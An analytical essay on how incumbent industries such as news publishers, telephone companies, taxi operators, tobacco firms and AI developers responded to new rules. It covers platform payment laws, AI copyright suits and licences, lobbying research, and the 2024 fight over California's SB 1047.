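American newspapers' advertising revenue fell by 57 percent in real terms between 2000 and 2009, according to industry figures cited in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021). Print advertising revenue alone fell from $48.7bn in 2000 to $18.9bn in 2012. Classified advertising accounted for about half of that $30bn fall. Much of it moved to websites for jobs, cars and homes, and to Craigslist, where most advertisements were free. The economists Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that Craigslist saved classified advertisers $5bn between 2000 and 2007.

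Craigslist and the job sites won this business without linking to news, so a fee on links made little sense as compensation for half of the loss. Publishers had a better argument about the other half, because Google and Facebook came to dominate online advertising and few newspapers could risk disappearing from either. But publishers wanted the platforms to keep linking as well as pay for the links, which weakened all of the publishers' threats.

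### Germany and Spain

Germany passed the first of the payment laws in March 2013. The law let publishers charge search engines and news aggregators for showing their articles, refuse permission or grant a free licence. Headlines and very brief excerpts remained free to use.

VG Media, a consortium of more than 200 publishers that included Axel Springer, took legal action against Google in June 2014. Google refused to pay, and from 23 October it stopped showing pictures and longer excerpts from any member that had not granted it a free licence. Axel Springer's chief executive said the company's traffic from Google searches fell by nearly 40 percent and its traffic from Google News by almost 80 percent. Axel Springer gave Google the free licence on 5 November.

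The law ended up helping Google against its smaller rivals. As Athey and colleagues point out, no other aggregator got a free licence, and German services such as GMX, Web.de and T-Online cut back or dropped their news pages. The German competition authority declined to act against Google in 2015. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that the law was unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission before passing it.

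Spain's law, which took effect in January 2015, required aggregators to pay publishers and barred publishers from waiving the fee, so Google could not use competition between publishers to obtain free licences. The association of large daily newspapers had lobbied for the law, while an association of periodical publishers opposed it and the competition regulator wanted changes. Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, arguing that a service without advertisements could not cover the fee. The large newspapers then urged the government to negotiate with Google. The service returned in 2022, after Spain had changed the law to let publishers negotiate individually.

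### What the closure did to readership

An aggregator can take readers away from newspapers, if people read only the headlines, or bring newspapers readers who would not otherwise have found the article. The Spanish closure let economists measure which effect was larger.

Athey and colleagues used the browsing records of more than 100,000 Spanish users of Microsoft products who had agreed to share them. They paired each Google News user with a non-user who read similar amounts and kinds of news after Google News closed in Spain. Because the two read alike once neither had Google News, any earlier difference in their reading was probably due to Google News. Across 2,317 pairs, the closure cut Google News users' total news reading by about 20 percent and their page views on publishers' own sites by about 10 percent.

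The closure of Google News hurt small publishers. The service had raised page views by about 26 percent at publishers outside the top 20, but had made no significant difference to total page views at the top 20. At those large papers, it had shifted readers from home pages, which earn a large share of advertising revenue, to articles. The closure reversed this shift and removed a source of readers for smaller publishers. The big newspapers got no fee from Google News, but they may have gained on these rivals.

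Calzada and Gil compared daily visits to 46 Spanish news sites with visits to French ones. Their 2016 draft estimated that visits to the Spanish sites fell 11 percent, and the published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* gives a range of 8 to 14 percent. In the draft, sports sites lost 17 percent of their visits, national and regional papers lost 8 percent, and business papers had no measurable loss. Sites in the lower half of the rankings lost 13 percent, and those in the upper half lost 8 percent.

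The two studies' results are less similar than their headline figures suggest. The 10 percent found by Athey and colleagues applies only to people who had used Google News, while Calzada and Gil's figure covers all visits. If a quarter of readers used Google News, a 10 percent fall among them would reduce total visits by only 2.5 percent. Calzada and Gil's estimate also depends on the comparison with France, since it was 17 to 20 percent before they allowed for the two countries' different trends. Some of the fall they measured probably had other causes. The study by Athey and colleagues covers only desktop computers and had support from Microsoft, which ran a competing aggregator. Smaller publishers lost more in both studies, and this is the safer conclusion.

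In Germany, Calzada and Gil found no significant effect on the publishers that held out, taken as a group. Axel Springer's sites lost 7 percent of their daily visits, much less than the company's own figures imply, because those counted only traffic from Google. But some of its best-known sites were falling in the national rankings while competitors kept their full listings, so each publisher had a reason to give in before the others did.

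### The European right and the French fines

The EU's 2019 copyright directive, which gave the record labels new rules for upload platforms, also gave press publishers a right over the online use of their articles for two years after publication. The right does not cover links or very short extracts, and journalists are entitled to a share of the income from it.

France was the first country to put the right into law, in July 2019. Google offered French publishers the choice it had given German publishers, a free licence or no excerpts. The French publishers complained to the competition authority, which ruled in April 2020 that Google was probably abusing its dominant position and ordered it to negotiate in good faith. The authority fined Google €500m in July 2021 for disobeying this order. In March 2024 it fined Google another €250m for breaking commitments it had made to settle the case.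 Among other things, Google had trained its chatbot on publishers' articles without telling them.

French publishers got much further with Google than German publishers did because a French regulator treated Google's refusal to pay as an abuse of market power. In January 2021 Google agreed to pay a group of 121 French publishers a reported $76m over three years. The fines, which went to the state, were roughly ten times as large. German publishers had the same European right but no comparable order to enforce it. Their collecting society asked Google for €420m for 2022 and settled in 2023 for an interim payment of €3.2m a year.

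### Australia: a threat, then a levy

Australia based its approach on competition policy instead of copyright. In 2019 its competition regulator concluded that publishers could not avoid dealing with Google and Facebook, and in February 2021 parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code. The code lets the treasurer "designate" a platform, which must then bargain with news businesses. If they cannot agree, a panel sets the price by final-offer arbitration, in which each side names one figure and the panel must pick one.

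Suppose the panel thinks a publisher's news is worth A$30m a year and the platform offers A$10m. If the publisher asks for A$60m, the platform's offer is closer and wins. If the publisher asks for A$45m, the publisher's offer is closer and wins. Extreme offers tend to lose, so both sides have reason to be moderate and to settle before a panel chooses for them.

Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week in February 2021. The government then amended the bill so that the treasurer had to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. Facebook restored news, and both companies signed deals with publishers. Rod Sims, who chaired the regulator at the time, later estimated the payments at more than A$200m a year, although the companies kept the terms confidential. The code led to these payments even though no treasurer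 designated a platform under it.

The threat worked only while the platforms wanted to carry news. In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, said it would not renew its deals, reportedly worth about A$70m a year. If the treasurer had designated Meta, it could have blocked news again and owed nothing.

The News Bargaining Incentive, which parliament passed on 20 August 2026, removes that option. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) sets out the terms. A large search or social media platform with more than A$250m of Australian advertising revenue owes a levy of 2.5 percent of that revenue, whether or not it carries news. It can reduce the levy by signing deals with at least eight news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large publisher reduces the levy by A$1.50, and each dollar paid to a small or medium one reduces it by A$2. No single deal can cover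 more than a quarter of the levy.

A platform with A$4bn of Australian advertising revenue would therefore owe A$100m. It could cancel the whole bill by paying large publishers about A$67m or smaller ones A$50m. Removing news from its service would not reduce the bill.

Publishers influenced the details until the last moment. In early August the government lowered the limit on one outlet's share of the levy from 25 percent to 17 percent. Nine and News Corp, two of the country's largest media companies, objected that this undervalued the businesses employing the most journalists. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that the government restored the 25 percent limit within days.

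The White House sided with the platforms and called the draft "foreign extortion" (Gray, 2026, *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice*). Meta argued that the levy breached Australia's trade agreement with the United States. The Australian government delayed the bill in June. It also narrowed the levy's base from all Australian revenue to digital advertising revenue, but raised the rate from 2.25 to 2.5 percent (AdNews, 2026, *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash*). After the bill passed, some Republicans called for retaliation, so a trade dispute still threatens the levy.

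### Canada: one platform pays and the other leaves

Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 also relied on bargaining and final-offer arbitration, but the government did not have to designate a platform before the duties applied. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, could exempt a platform that reached enough fair deals with news businesses on its own. The law treated a link to an article as a use that required payment.

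Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada from August 2023. Google threatened to remove Canadian news from its search results, but in November it agreed to pay C$100m a year, adjusted for inflation, compared with about C$172m under the government's draft formula. Google needed news more than Meta did, because its search engine would be worse without it. Meta said that news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds.

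A year after Meta's block began, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Despite gains on other networks, they had lost 43 percent across all the social networks it tracked. Almost 30 percent of local outlets had stopped posting on social media.

Engagement doesn't measure readers or income, and nobody has a reliable figure for the money publishers lost. Before the block, Meta claimed to send Canadian publishers 1.9 billion clicks a year, worth C$230m. If that were right, publishers would have lost more from Meta than they gained from Google, but Meta had an incentive to choose a high figure. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from the union that represents many media workers, says 142 local news outlets closed in five years.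 Some of those closures came before the block, and others would have happened without it.

Meta's block was still in place in November 2026, according to *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026). Meta's head of public policy in Canada said that trade talks with the United States would "very likely" resolve the matter, in an interview quoted in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026). *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) describes the rumoured terms, which come from one anonymous official. Under these terms, Meta would restore news, win an exemption without paying for links, and resume talks about licensing Canadian articles for its AI products. The culture minister has declined to discuss any talks, and Unifor wants him to refuse any deal worth less than Google's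 C$100m a year.

Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, argues that Canada has already largely abandoned the policy, citing about C$1.5bn of public money for culture and news in its 2026 budget. Google's payments continue, but its agreement ends in 2029.

| Law | How a platform could avoid paying | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2013 | Insist on a free licence | Google paid nothing; the law became unenforceable in 2019 |
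| Spain, 2014 | Close the service | Google News closed until 2022 |
| EU right in France, 2019 | Insist on a free licence, until the regulator stepped in | Paid deals and €750m in fines |
| Australia, 2021 | Sign deals first, or drop news | Deals worth an estimated A$200m a year; Meta did not renew its own |
| Canada, 2023 | Drop news | Google pays C$100m a year; Meta blocks news |
| Australia, 2026 | Sign deals with at least eight news businesses | Levy passed in August |

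Even the laws that worked may soon cover less of the market. MediaPolicy.ca argues that Canada's act was out of date almost from the start, because Google is replacing lists of links with answers written by AI. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent when it did not. Canadian legislators have recommended updating the act for AI, while Australia's new levy excludes AI platforms.

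### Licensing to AI companies or suing them

AI companies copy news articles to train their models, and their chatbots fetch current articles to answer questions, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The United States had no law specifically requiring them to pay publishers for either use. A federal bill to let publishers bargain jointly with platforms never reached a floor vote, so publishers had to sign licences or sue under copyright law.

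The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT launched, for an undisclosed price. Axel Springer signed a deal that December covering both training and summaries of its articles in ChatGPT. Press reports valued it at tens of millions of euros over three years. Axel Springer had once held out against Google for two weeks, but it was among the first to sell to OpenAI. In May 2024 News Corp signed a five-year deal that its own Wall Street Journal valued at up to $250m, partly in credits for OpenAI's services.

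The New York Times negotiated with OpenAI for months and then sued it and Microsoft in December 2023. The lawsuit cost the paper $10.8m in 2024. The Times still licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025, for a reported $20m to $25m a year, just under 1 percent of its revenue. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth at most $50m a year, or about 0.5 percent of its revenue, though that revenue includes book publishing and property websites. On these rough figures, the Times did no worse than News Corp relative to revenue.

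The comparison can't show which choice was better, because lawsuits and licences affect each other. Lawsuits make unlicensed copying risky, which gives AI companies more reason to buy licences. Every publisher benefits from that risk, but the Times and a few others pay the legal bills, as Olson's theory of collective action predicts. Licences may also help the lawsuits, because if publishers can sell articles for training, copying them without permission arguably harms a real market. Two judges rejected similar arguments from book authors in 2025. One found the argument circular, because a lost fee counts as harm only if the copier needed permission.

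### The fair-use ruling to come

The Times's case now includes other news publishers, and the judge has not yet decided whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that training and retrieval serve the same purpose as the original articles, to bring news to readers, and that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news in particular. OpenAI replies that training transforms the articles into something new. Its expert found 24 word-for-word copies in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, a billion chats would contain about 1,200. The publishers have also asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and hiding its tools for searching them, according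 to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, arguing that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" and that the Times's reading of the law would subsidise old media companies (The New Indian Express, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*, 2026). The department's opinion does not bind the judge.

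The sums at stake are far larger than any licence. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the legal minimum of $750 a work in damages, that would come to $8.1bn. The total depends on whether the court counts each article separately, as the publishers want, and two orders this year have narrowed their claims. In July a judge approved a $1.5bn settlement between the AI company Anthropic and a group of authors, but that case was about pirated copies of books. The judge had held that the training itself was fair use. Newspapers are less likely to win money over piracy, because AI companies could copy most of their articles from the open web.

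A ruling for OpenAI would give AI companies much less reason to pay for old articles, though publishers could still sell new ones, especially from behind a paywall. Publishers may also find it easier to charge for retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers, than for training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that retrieval probably was not. Axel Springer has licensed its articles to OpenAI for both uses since 2023, so its income from OpenAI depends less on the ruling than it would if the licence covered only training.

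## Comparing the episodes, and what studies of many industries find

Courts have yet to decide the main copyright suits over AI, so it is too soon to tell whether publishers and record labels gained more influence over the rules by suing or by licensing. Most of the older disputes have ended and can be roughly compared.

Each episode in the table has scores for three tests of influence, in this order: how closely the final rule matched the industry's first demand, how well the old rule survived, and how the industry fared against similar actors that chose differently. A 2 means the industry did well, 1 partly well and 0 badly. A dash means the test does not apply, either because the industry wanted the old rule changed or because there is no good match to compare it with. A question mark means the judgement is doubtful.

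| Episode | Stance | Timing | First demand | Final rule | Years the old rule survived | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and radio news, 1933 | Obstruct | Late? | No wire-service news on the radio | No limits | 1 (Biltmore limits) | 0, 0, – |
| AT&T and outside equipment, 1948 | Obstruct | Early | No outside equipment | Any registered equipment | 28 | 0, 2, – |
| AT&T and MCI, 1963 | Obstruct | Early | No rival carriers | Competition, and AT&T's break-up | 6 for private lines, 14 for ordinary calls | 0, 1, – |
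| Newspapers and telephone companies, 1980 | Obstruct | Early | No publishing by telephone companies | Limits that expired in 2000 | 9 (1982 ban) | 1, 2?, – |
| Record companies and digital tape, 1987 | Obstruct, then engage | Early | No recorders on sale | Copy limits and royalties; computers exempt | 5 | 1, 1?, – |
| Record companies and internet copyright, 1995 | Engage | Early | Ban on breaking locks; liability for providers | The ban, with safe harbours | Wanted change | 1, –, – |
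| Local telephone companies and the 1996 Act | Engage, then obstruct | Early | Entry into long distance | Entry in every state; no duty to lease the full platform | Wanted change | 2, –, 2? |
| Record companies and Napster, 1999 | Obstruct | Late | No unlicensed services | Such services are liable | Still in force | 2, 2?, 1? |
| Broadband providers and net neutrality, 2010 | Obstruct | Late | No federal rule | No federal rule; some state laws | Interrupted twice | 2?, 1?, – |
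| US taxis and Uber, 2010 | Obstruct | Late? | Same rules for Uber | Separate, lighter rules | 3 (California) | 0, 0, 0 |
| German taxis and Uber, 2014 | Obstruct | Early | No unlicensed drivers | Ban, and the return-to-base duty | Still in force | 2, 2, 2? |
| Swedish taxis and Uber, 2014 | Engage | Early? | Same taxes for Uber | Licensed drivers, reported fares | Until 2021 (taximeter) | 2, 1?, 2? |
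| German publishers and Google, 2009 | Engage | Late | Payment for excerpts | Free licences | Wanted change | 0, –, 0 |
| French publishers and Google, 2019 | Engage | Late | Payment for excerpts | Some paid deals | Wanted change | 1, –, 2? |
| Australian publishers and platforms, 2019 | Engage | Late | Payment for news | Levy, reduced by deals | Wanted change | 2?, –, 2? |
| Canadian publishers and platforms, 2023 | Engage | Late | Payment for news | Google pays; Meta blocks news | Wanted change | 1, –, 1? |

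Some of the question marks need explaining. Radio had a mass audience by 1933 but its news services were new, so the publishers acted late judged by the audience and early judged by the news services. The record companies score 2 on Napster because the courts gave them the ruling they wanted, although file-sharing continued. Broadband providers avoided a lasting federal rule but became subject to several state rules. Australia's levy is less than four months old and faces a trade dispute. All comparisons between countries are doubtful because their laws already differed.

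On the first test, the eight industries that only obstructed averaged a score of 0.9, the six that only engaged averaged 1.2, and the two that did both averaged 1.5. The eight that acted early averaged 1.1, and the eight that acted late averaged 1.0. These gaps are too small to trust. If American pressure weakened the Australian levy enough to lower its score to 1, the gap between engagement and obstruction would shrink by more than half. The episodes are also not a random sample, and several involve the same companies.

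The venue fits the scores better than stance or timing does. All three obstructing industries that scored 2 (record companies, broadband providers and German taxi operators) won in court. The four that scored 0 relied mainly on a regulator that changed its mind or, for the newspapers in 1933, on a private agreement. An industry in court needs a favourable law and money for lawyers, but it can often bring the case itself and doesn't need officials to stay friendly. Courts are a good venue only while the law stays favourable, as AT&T discovered in the Hush-A-Phone case.

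### The advantage of defending an existing rule

Famous disputes make a misleading sample, because people remember the technologies that broke through. Baumgartner and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of 98 issues in Washington. They picked organisations at random from lobbying reports, with more active ones having a higher chance of being chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The answers ranged from trade relations with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

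Baumgartner and colleagues identified 214 "sides", meaning groups of people who wanted the same outcome whether or not they worked together. The most common goal was to protect an existing policy, which was also one of the best single predictors of success. They report that resources mattered much less, explaining under 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, partly because rich and poor groups often shared a side. About 40 percent of the advocates were government officials. In an earlier paper from the project, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that defenders of the status quo lobbied far less than challengers did.

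An industry that obstructs is usually defending the status quo, so it should win more often than an equally skilful industry that needs a new law. German taxi operators deserve credit for acting quickly, but they also had this advantage. French publishers had to obtain a new right and then get someone to enforce it, so their score of 1 in the table may represent more influence than some of the 2s.

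When the challengers in the study did win, policy tended to change a great deal, much as it did for AT&T after decades of successful defence. The sample leans towards issues before Congress and probably undercounts those that only agencies or courts handled, even though those bodies settled many of the disputes in the table.

### Lobbying before a rule is public

US agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then issue a final version. Most research compares the two versions, which misses whatever happened before the proposal. Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011) looked at 19 federal transport rules on which the agency had asked for views before drafting anything. Her team surveyed 133 people who had sent written comments at that stage and asked whether they had also spoken privately to officials.

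Of the 126 who answered, 49 had done so, most of them face to face, and 25 of the 49 thought it had a moderate or large effect. Yackee then compared what each person had asked for with how the agency's plans changed. Of the 133, 91 got a change in the direction they wanted, and 68 of those 91 had wanted less regulation. Private contact still made a difference after she allowed for other influences, such as orders from Congress and White House review. Six of the 19 rules never reached the proposal stage, and she found tentative evidence that private lobbying helped stop rules.

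Respondents rated their own influence, so they may have exaggerated it. The measure of success is also generous, since every opponent of an abandoned rule counts as having won, including those whose arguments nobody used. Still, the study suggests that an industry can also be "early" if it gets involved before officials have drafted an agency rule, though the technology may already have been popular for years by then.

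Industries get another chance to influence a rule when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. They found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rule, and that changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied. This supports the idea that unity explains some of the scores. German publishers gave in to Google one at a time, and American newspapers disagreed among themselves over the bill to restrict the telephone companies. But the 1998 copyright bill passed the Senate unanimously once the main industries had agreed on it. However, firms may unite because a rule threatens them all in the same way, so unity is hard to treat as a separate cause.

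Public comments seem to give businesses less of an advantage. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used a language model to extract every source cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and comments from trade associations cited 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which suggests that firms leave the legal argument to their associations.

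The study looked for "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, and found little support for it in comments alone. This fits Yackee's finding that private contact matters. But citations measure information imperfectly, because a developer may tell an agency something valuable about its own product that no published source contains. The study also did not test whether the evidence changed any rule. It cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment.

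### Popular entrants and the public interest

Popularity counts for more when the people deciding face voters. Uber's popularity with passengers helped it with city councils and state legislatures, and may have mattered far more than the taxi operators' tactics. In the 40-city study, organised taxi interests reduced approvals only somewhat. Napster had tens of millions of enthusiastic users but lost, because judges had to apply copyright law whatever the users wanted.

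An industry can also try to make an entrant unpopular. *Entrepreneurship in Regulated Markets* (Gurses and Ozcan, 2015) compares two attempts to sell subscription television in the United States. In the over-the-air version, a station broadcast a scrambled signal and a box in the customer's home unscrambled it. In 1949 Zenith, a television manufacturer, asked the FCC for permission to test this. Cinemas, which depended on ticket sales, and existing broadcasters, which depended on advertising, organised against it.

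Broadcasters called their own service "free TV" and the new subscription service "pay TV", and warned that pay TV would cost the average family $1,156 a year, about $10,000 in 2013 dollars. Members of Congress introduced five bills to ban it in 1956. After several postponements, a trial began in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1962 with 300 subscribers. It reached 5,000 by 1965, but Zenith needed 20,000 to make a profit. The FCC authorised the service nationally in 1969 but restricted what it could show.

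Cable operators began at about the same time by running wires from hilltop antennas to rural homes that could not receive a signal. Broadcasters welcomed them because they brought more viewers, and the FCC left them alone through the 1950s. When cable companies began offering paid programmes, the broadcasters and cinemas fought them too. In 1964 California's voters banned a pay service by two to one. Courts overturned the ban, but the company had already gone bankrupt. The FCC restricted cable heavily from 1965.

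By that time cable had customers and allies. Operators promoted it to schools, churches and ethnic minorities as a source of more varied programmes, and academics and a presidential committee supported them. In 1977 a court ruled that the FCC's limits on paid programmes violated the operators' right to free speech. In 1983 over-the-air subscription television had 1.5 million customers and pay cable had 28 million.

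| | Over-the-air pay TV | Pay cable |
|---|---|---|
| How it entered | As a rival to broadcasters | As a service that extended their reach |
| Regulator at the start | The FCC, whose permission it needed | None |
| Main appeal for support | To the FCC | To viewers, schools, academics and politicians |
| Years from first launch or request to a broad opposition campaign | About 5 | About 15 |

Gurses and Ozcan credit cable's success to the way its operators presented it. Cable and Zenith's service had the same opponents and the same eventual regulator, which makes this a better comparison than most. But cable could carry many more channels, and it started outside the FCC's jurisdiction because it used wires instead of the airwaves. The broadcasters needed a new rule to stop cable, while Zenith needed a new rule to start, so the advantage of the status quo would also predict that cable would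 do better. The case also shows that successful obstruction is easy to overlook, since the broadcasters' campaign held back Zenith's service for 20 years and few people now know that the service existed.

Their later study of internet technologies, *Digitalisation versus regulation* (Gurses, Yakis-Douglas and Ozcan), has the same difficulty. It includes two entrants with opposite fates. In 1996 a trade association of telephone carriers asked the FCC to regulate internet calls like long-distance service. The FCC never ruled on the petition, and by 2013 a quarter of American households made their calls over the internet. Aereo, which launched in 2012, let people watch broadcast television online by renting each subscriber a tiny antenna in its own facility. The company hoped that having one antenna per person would exempt it from the fees that cable companies paid. Broadcasters sued in less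 than two weeks and won in the Supreme Court in 2014, and Aereo went bankrupt.

The paper argues that internet telephone companies won by promising cheaper calls for everyone, economic growth and future inventions, while Aereo's benefits reached only its subscribers. Venue seems at least as important. Aereo had to persuade judges that it was not doing what cable companies did, whereas the internet telephone companies' rivals had to persuade an agency to act.

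### Whether weak firms obstruct and strong firms engage

Firms choose how to respond to a new rule, and those with poor prospects under it have more reason to fight it. Firms that obstruct would therefore tend to decline even if obstruction never harmed them. The best evidence on this comes from cases where firms in the same industry faced the same rule with different prospects.

California's zero-emission vehicle mandate, first issued in 1990, required carmakers to sell a rising share of clean cars, with credits for different kinds. Wesseling (2015), in *Strategies of Incumbent Car Manufacturers in Sustainability Transitions*, classified 1,140 comments that carmakers and their associations made on four changes to it. At first the companies mostly tried to stop the mandate. General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and car dealers sued, and the lawsuits helped loosen the mandate in 2003. Over the next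 decade the companies' opposition nearly vanished.

| Rule change | Carmakers' opposing comments | Carmakers' supporting comments | Associations' opposing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | More than 300 | 0 | 26 |
| 2003 | 87 | 6 | 24 |
| 2008 | 51 | 77 | 16 |
| 2012 | 7 | 63 | 53 |

The companies stopped objecting even though the 2012 change was the first to make the mandate stricter. Wesseling's explanation is that they had invested in different ways of complying and now wanted rules that suited their own cars. Toyota, which led in hybrids, wanted credits for them, while General Motors and DaimlerChrysler argued against such credits. In 2008 Toyota won credit for plug-in hybrids that could go only 10 miles on electricity, and it later sold a Prius that could go 11. In 2012 BMW won a new category for electric cars with a small back-up engine, like the one it was about to launch.

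Engagement helped these companies, but they engaged because they had something to sell. Their earlier obstruction had also helped them, by winning a looser rule and more time. The figures understate the remaining opposition, because the associations kept up theirs after their members had turned polite. In 2012 more than three-quarters of the associations' comments were hostile. For this reason, Wesseling recommends that regulators talk to firms individually. The comments also leave out private lobbying, and government rescues had made open resistance awkward for General Motors and Chrysler. The change was not permanent either. In 2025 the industry's main trade association backed a successful campaign in Congress to withdraw federal permission for California's later and much stricter rule.

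The contrast is even sharper in tobacco, where companies took opposite sides on one law. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States. From about 2000 it supported giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco, and it backed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which passed in June 2009. Its largest rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the act, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

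The nickname had some justification. The Act restricted advertising, which made it harder for smaller brands to take customers from famous ones. Any cigarette introduced after February 2007 needed FDA clearance, which gave existing brands an advantage over new ones. The FDA could not ban cigarettes altogether or require makers to remove all the nicotine. A company with half the market could do well under these terms, and Philip Morris still had about half the market ten years later.

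Philip Morris's rivals also made some gains. Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued within months, but in 2012 an appeals court upheld most of the Act. That year another court threw out the FDA's first set of graphic warning labels, in a case that Reynolds and other companies brought without Philip Morris. Philip Morris benefited from the ruling without paying for the case. Lorillard depended on its menthol brand, Newport, and the Act exempted menthol from its ban on flavoured cigarettes. A later FDA proposal to remove the exemption was withdrawn in January 2025.

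By the first test Philip Morris had more influence, since it got most of the law it supported. But its rivals could not have copied its success by endorsing the same bill, because the bill suited the market leader. The two strategies also complemented each other to some extent, with Philip Morris making the law tolerable and its rivals narrowing it in court. Philip Morris itself sued in 2015, alongside Reynolds, over the FDA's attempt to review changes to cigarette labels.

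### Buying the entrant

Incumbents with enough money can avoid choosing between engagement and obstruction by buying the company that threatens them. *Coopting Disruption*, by the law professors Lemley and Wansley, describes this as one of several tactics that the largest technology companies combine. The others are investing in start-ups to influence them, giving or withholding access to data, and inviting regulation that small rivals can't afford to follow. Philip Morris's support for the 2009 Act resembles the last tactic.

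An incumbent can often outbid everyone else for a start-up that threatens it, for a reason the economist Kenneth Arrow helped to explain. Suppose the incumbent earns $100m a year and competition from the start-up would cut this to $50m. The start-up would earn $30m, because competition lowers prices. Another buyer would value the start-up at $30m a year, but the incumbent would value it at $50m, the profit it would otherwise lose. The incumbent could therefore outbid other buyers, shelve the product and still earn more than if it had to compete.

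Lemley and Wansley's clearest example is Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote beforehand that networks like Instagram "could be very disruptive to us". On the day of the purchase he told a colleague, "The thing about startups though is you can often acquire them". Lemley and Wansley want the law to presume such purchases illegal when the buyer is a monopolist. But it is hard to prove what would have happened otherwise, since a start-up may need the buyer's money to grow. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the government's attempt to undo the Instagram purchase, finding that Facebook's owner, Meta, no longer had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. TikTok's rise also counts against Lemley and Wansley's claim that no newcomer had threatened the technology giants in 20 years.

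Some of the industries in the table used milder versions of this tactic. The local telephone companies bought AT&T and MCI after winning the fight over leased lines, and the record labels took shares in Spotify as part of the payment for a licence. Taxi operators didn't have this option, since thousands of small firms would have had to share the cost of buying Uber.

A company that buys into an entrant also takes on the entrant's legal problems. In December 2018 Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA, paid $12.8bn for 35 percent of Juul, the leading maker of e-cigarettes. Juul then faced lawsuits and regulatory action over vaping by teenagers. By the end of 2022 Altria valued its stake at $250m, and a few months later it gave up the shares in return for a licence to some of Juul's heated-tobacco technology.

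## 2023 to December 2026: Who engaged with frontier AI rules, who opposed them, and what each got

Like the tobacco companies in 2009, the developers of frontier AI have taken opposite sides on the same bills, and one of the largest has since changed sides. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one. That July OpenAI and other developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and in October President Biden issued an executive order on AI. States made the first serious attempts at binding American rules.

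### California: a veto, then a narrower law

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100m to train, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Developers would have had to write safety protocols, undergo yearly audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

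In a letter on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle weapons risks, that "a patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation and that companies might leave California. Anthropic (2024) had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, objecting mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred, because the best safety practices were still a matter of research. Legislators then scrapped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm. In its own letter on 21 August, Anthropic judged the amended bill to be halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

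Anthropic still had complaints about the short deadline for reporting incidents, the breadth of the whistleblower protections and the requirement that cloud providers check who their customers were. Google and Meta had also sent letters of concern, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

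Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, giving its opponents the outcome they wanted, but his reasons differed from OpenAI's. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost and ignored how people used them, and warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He disagreed that California had no role in addressing national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". OpenAI had also pointed to Biden's executive order as evidence that the federal government was already acting, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

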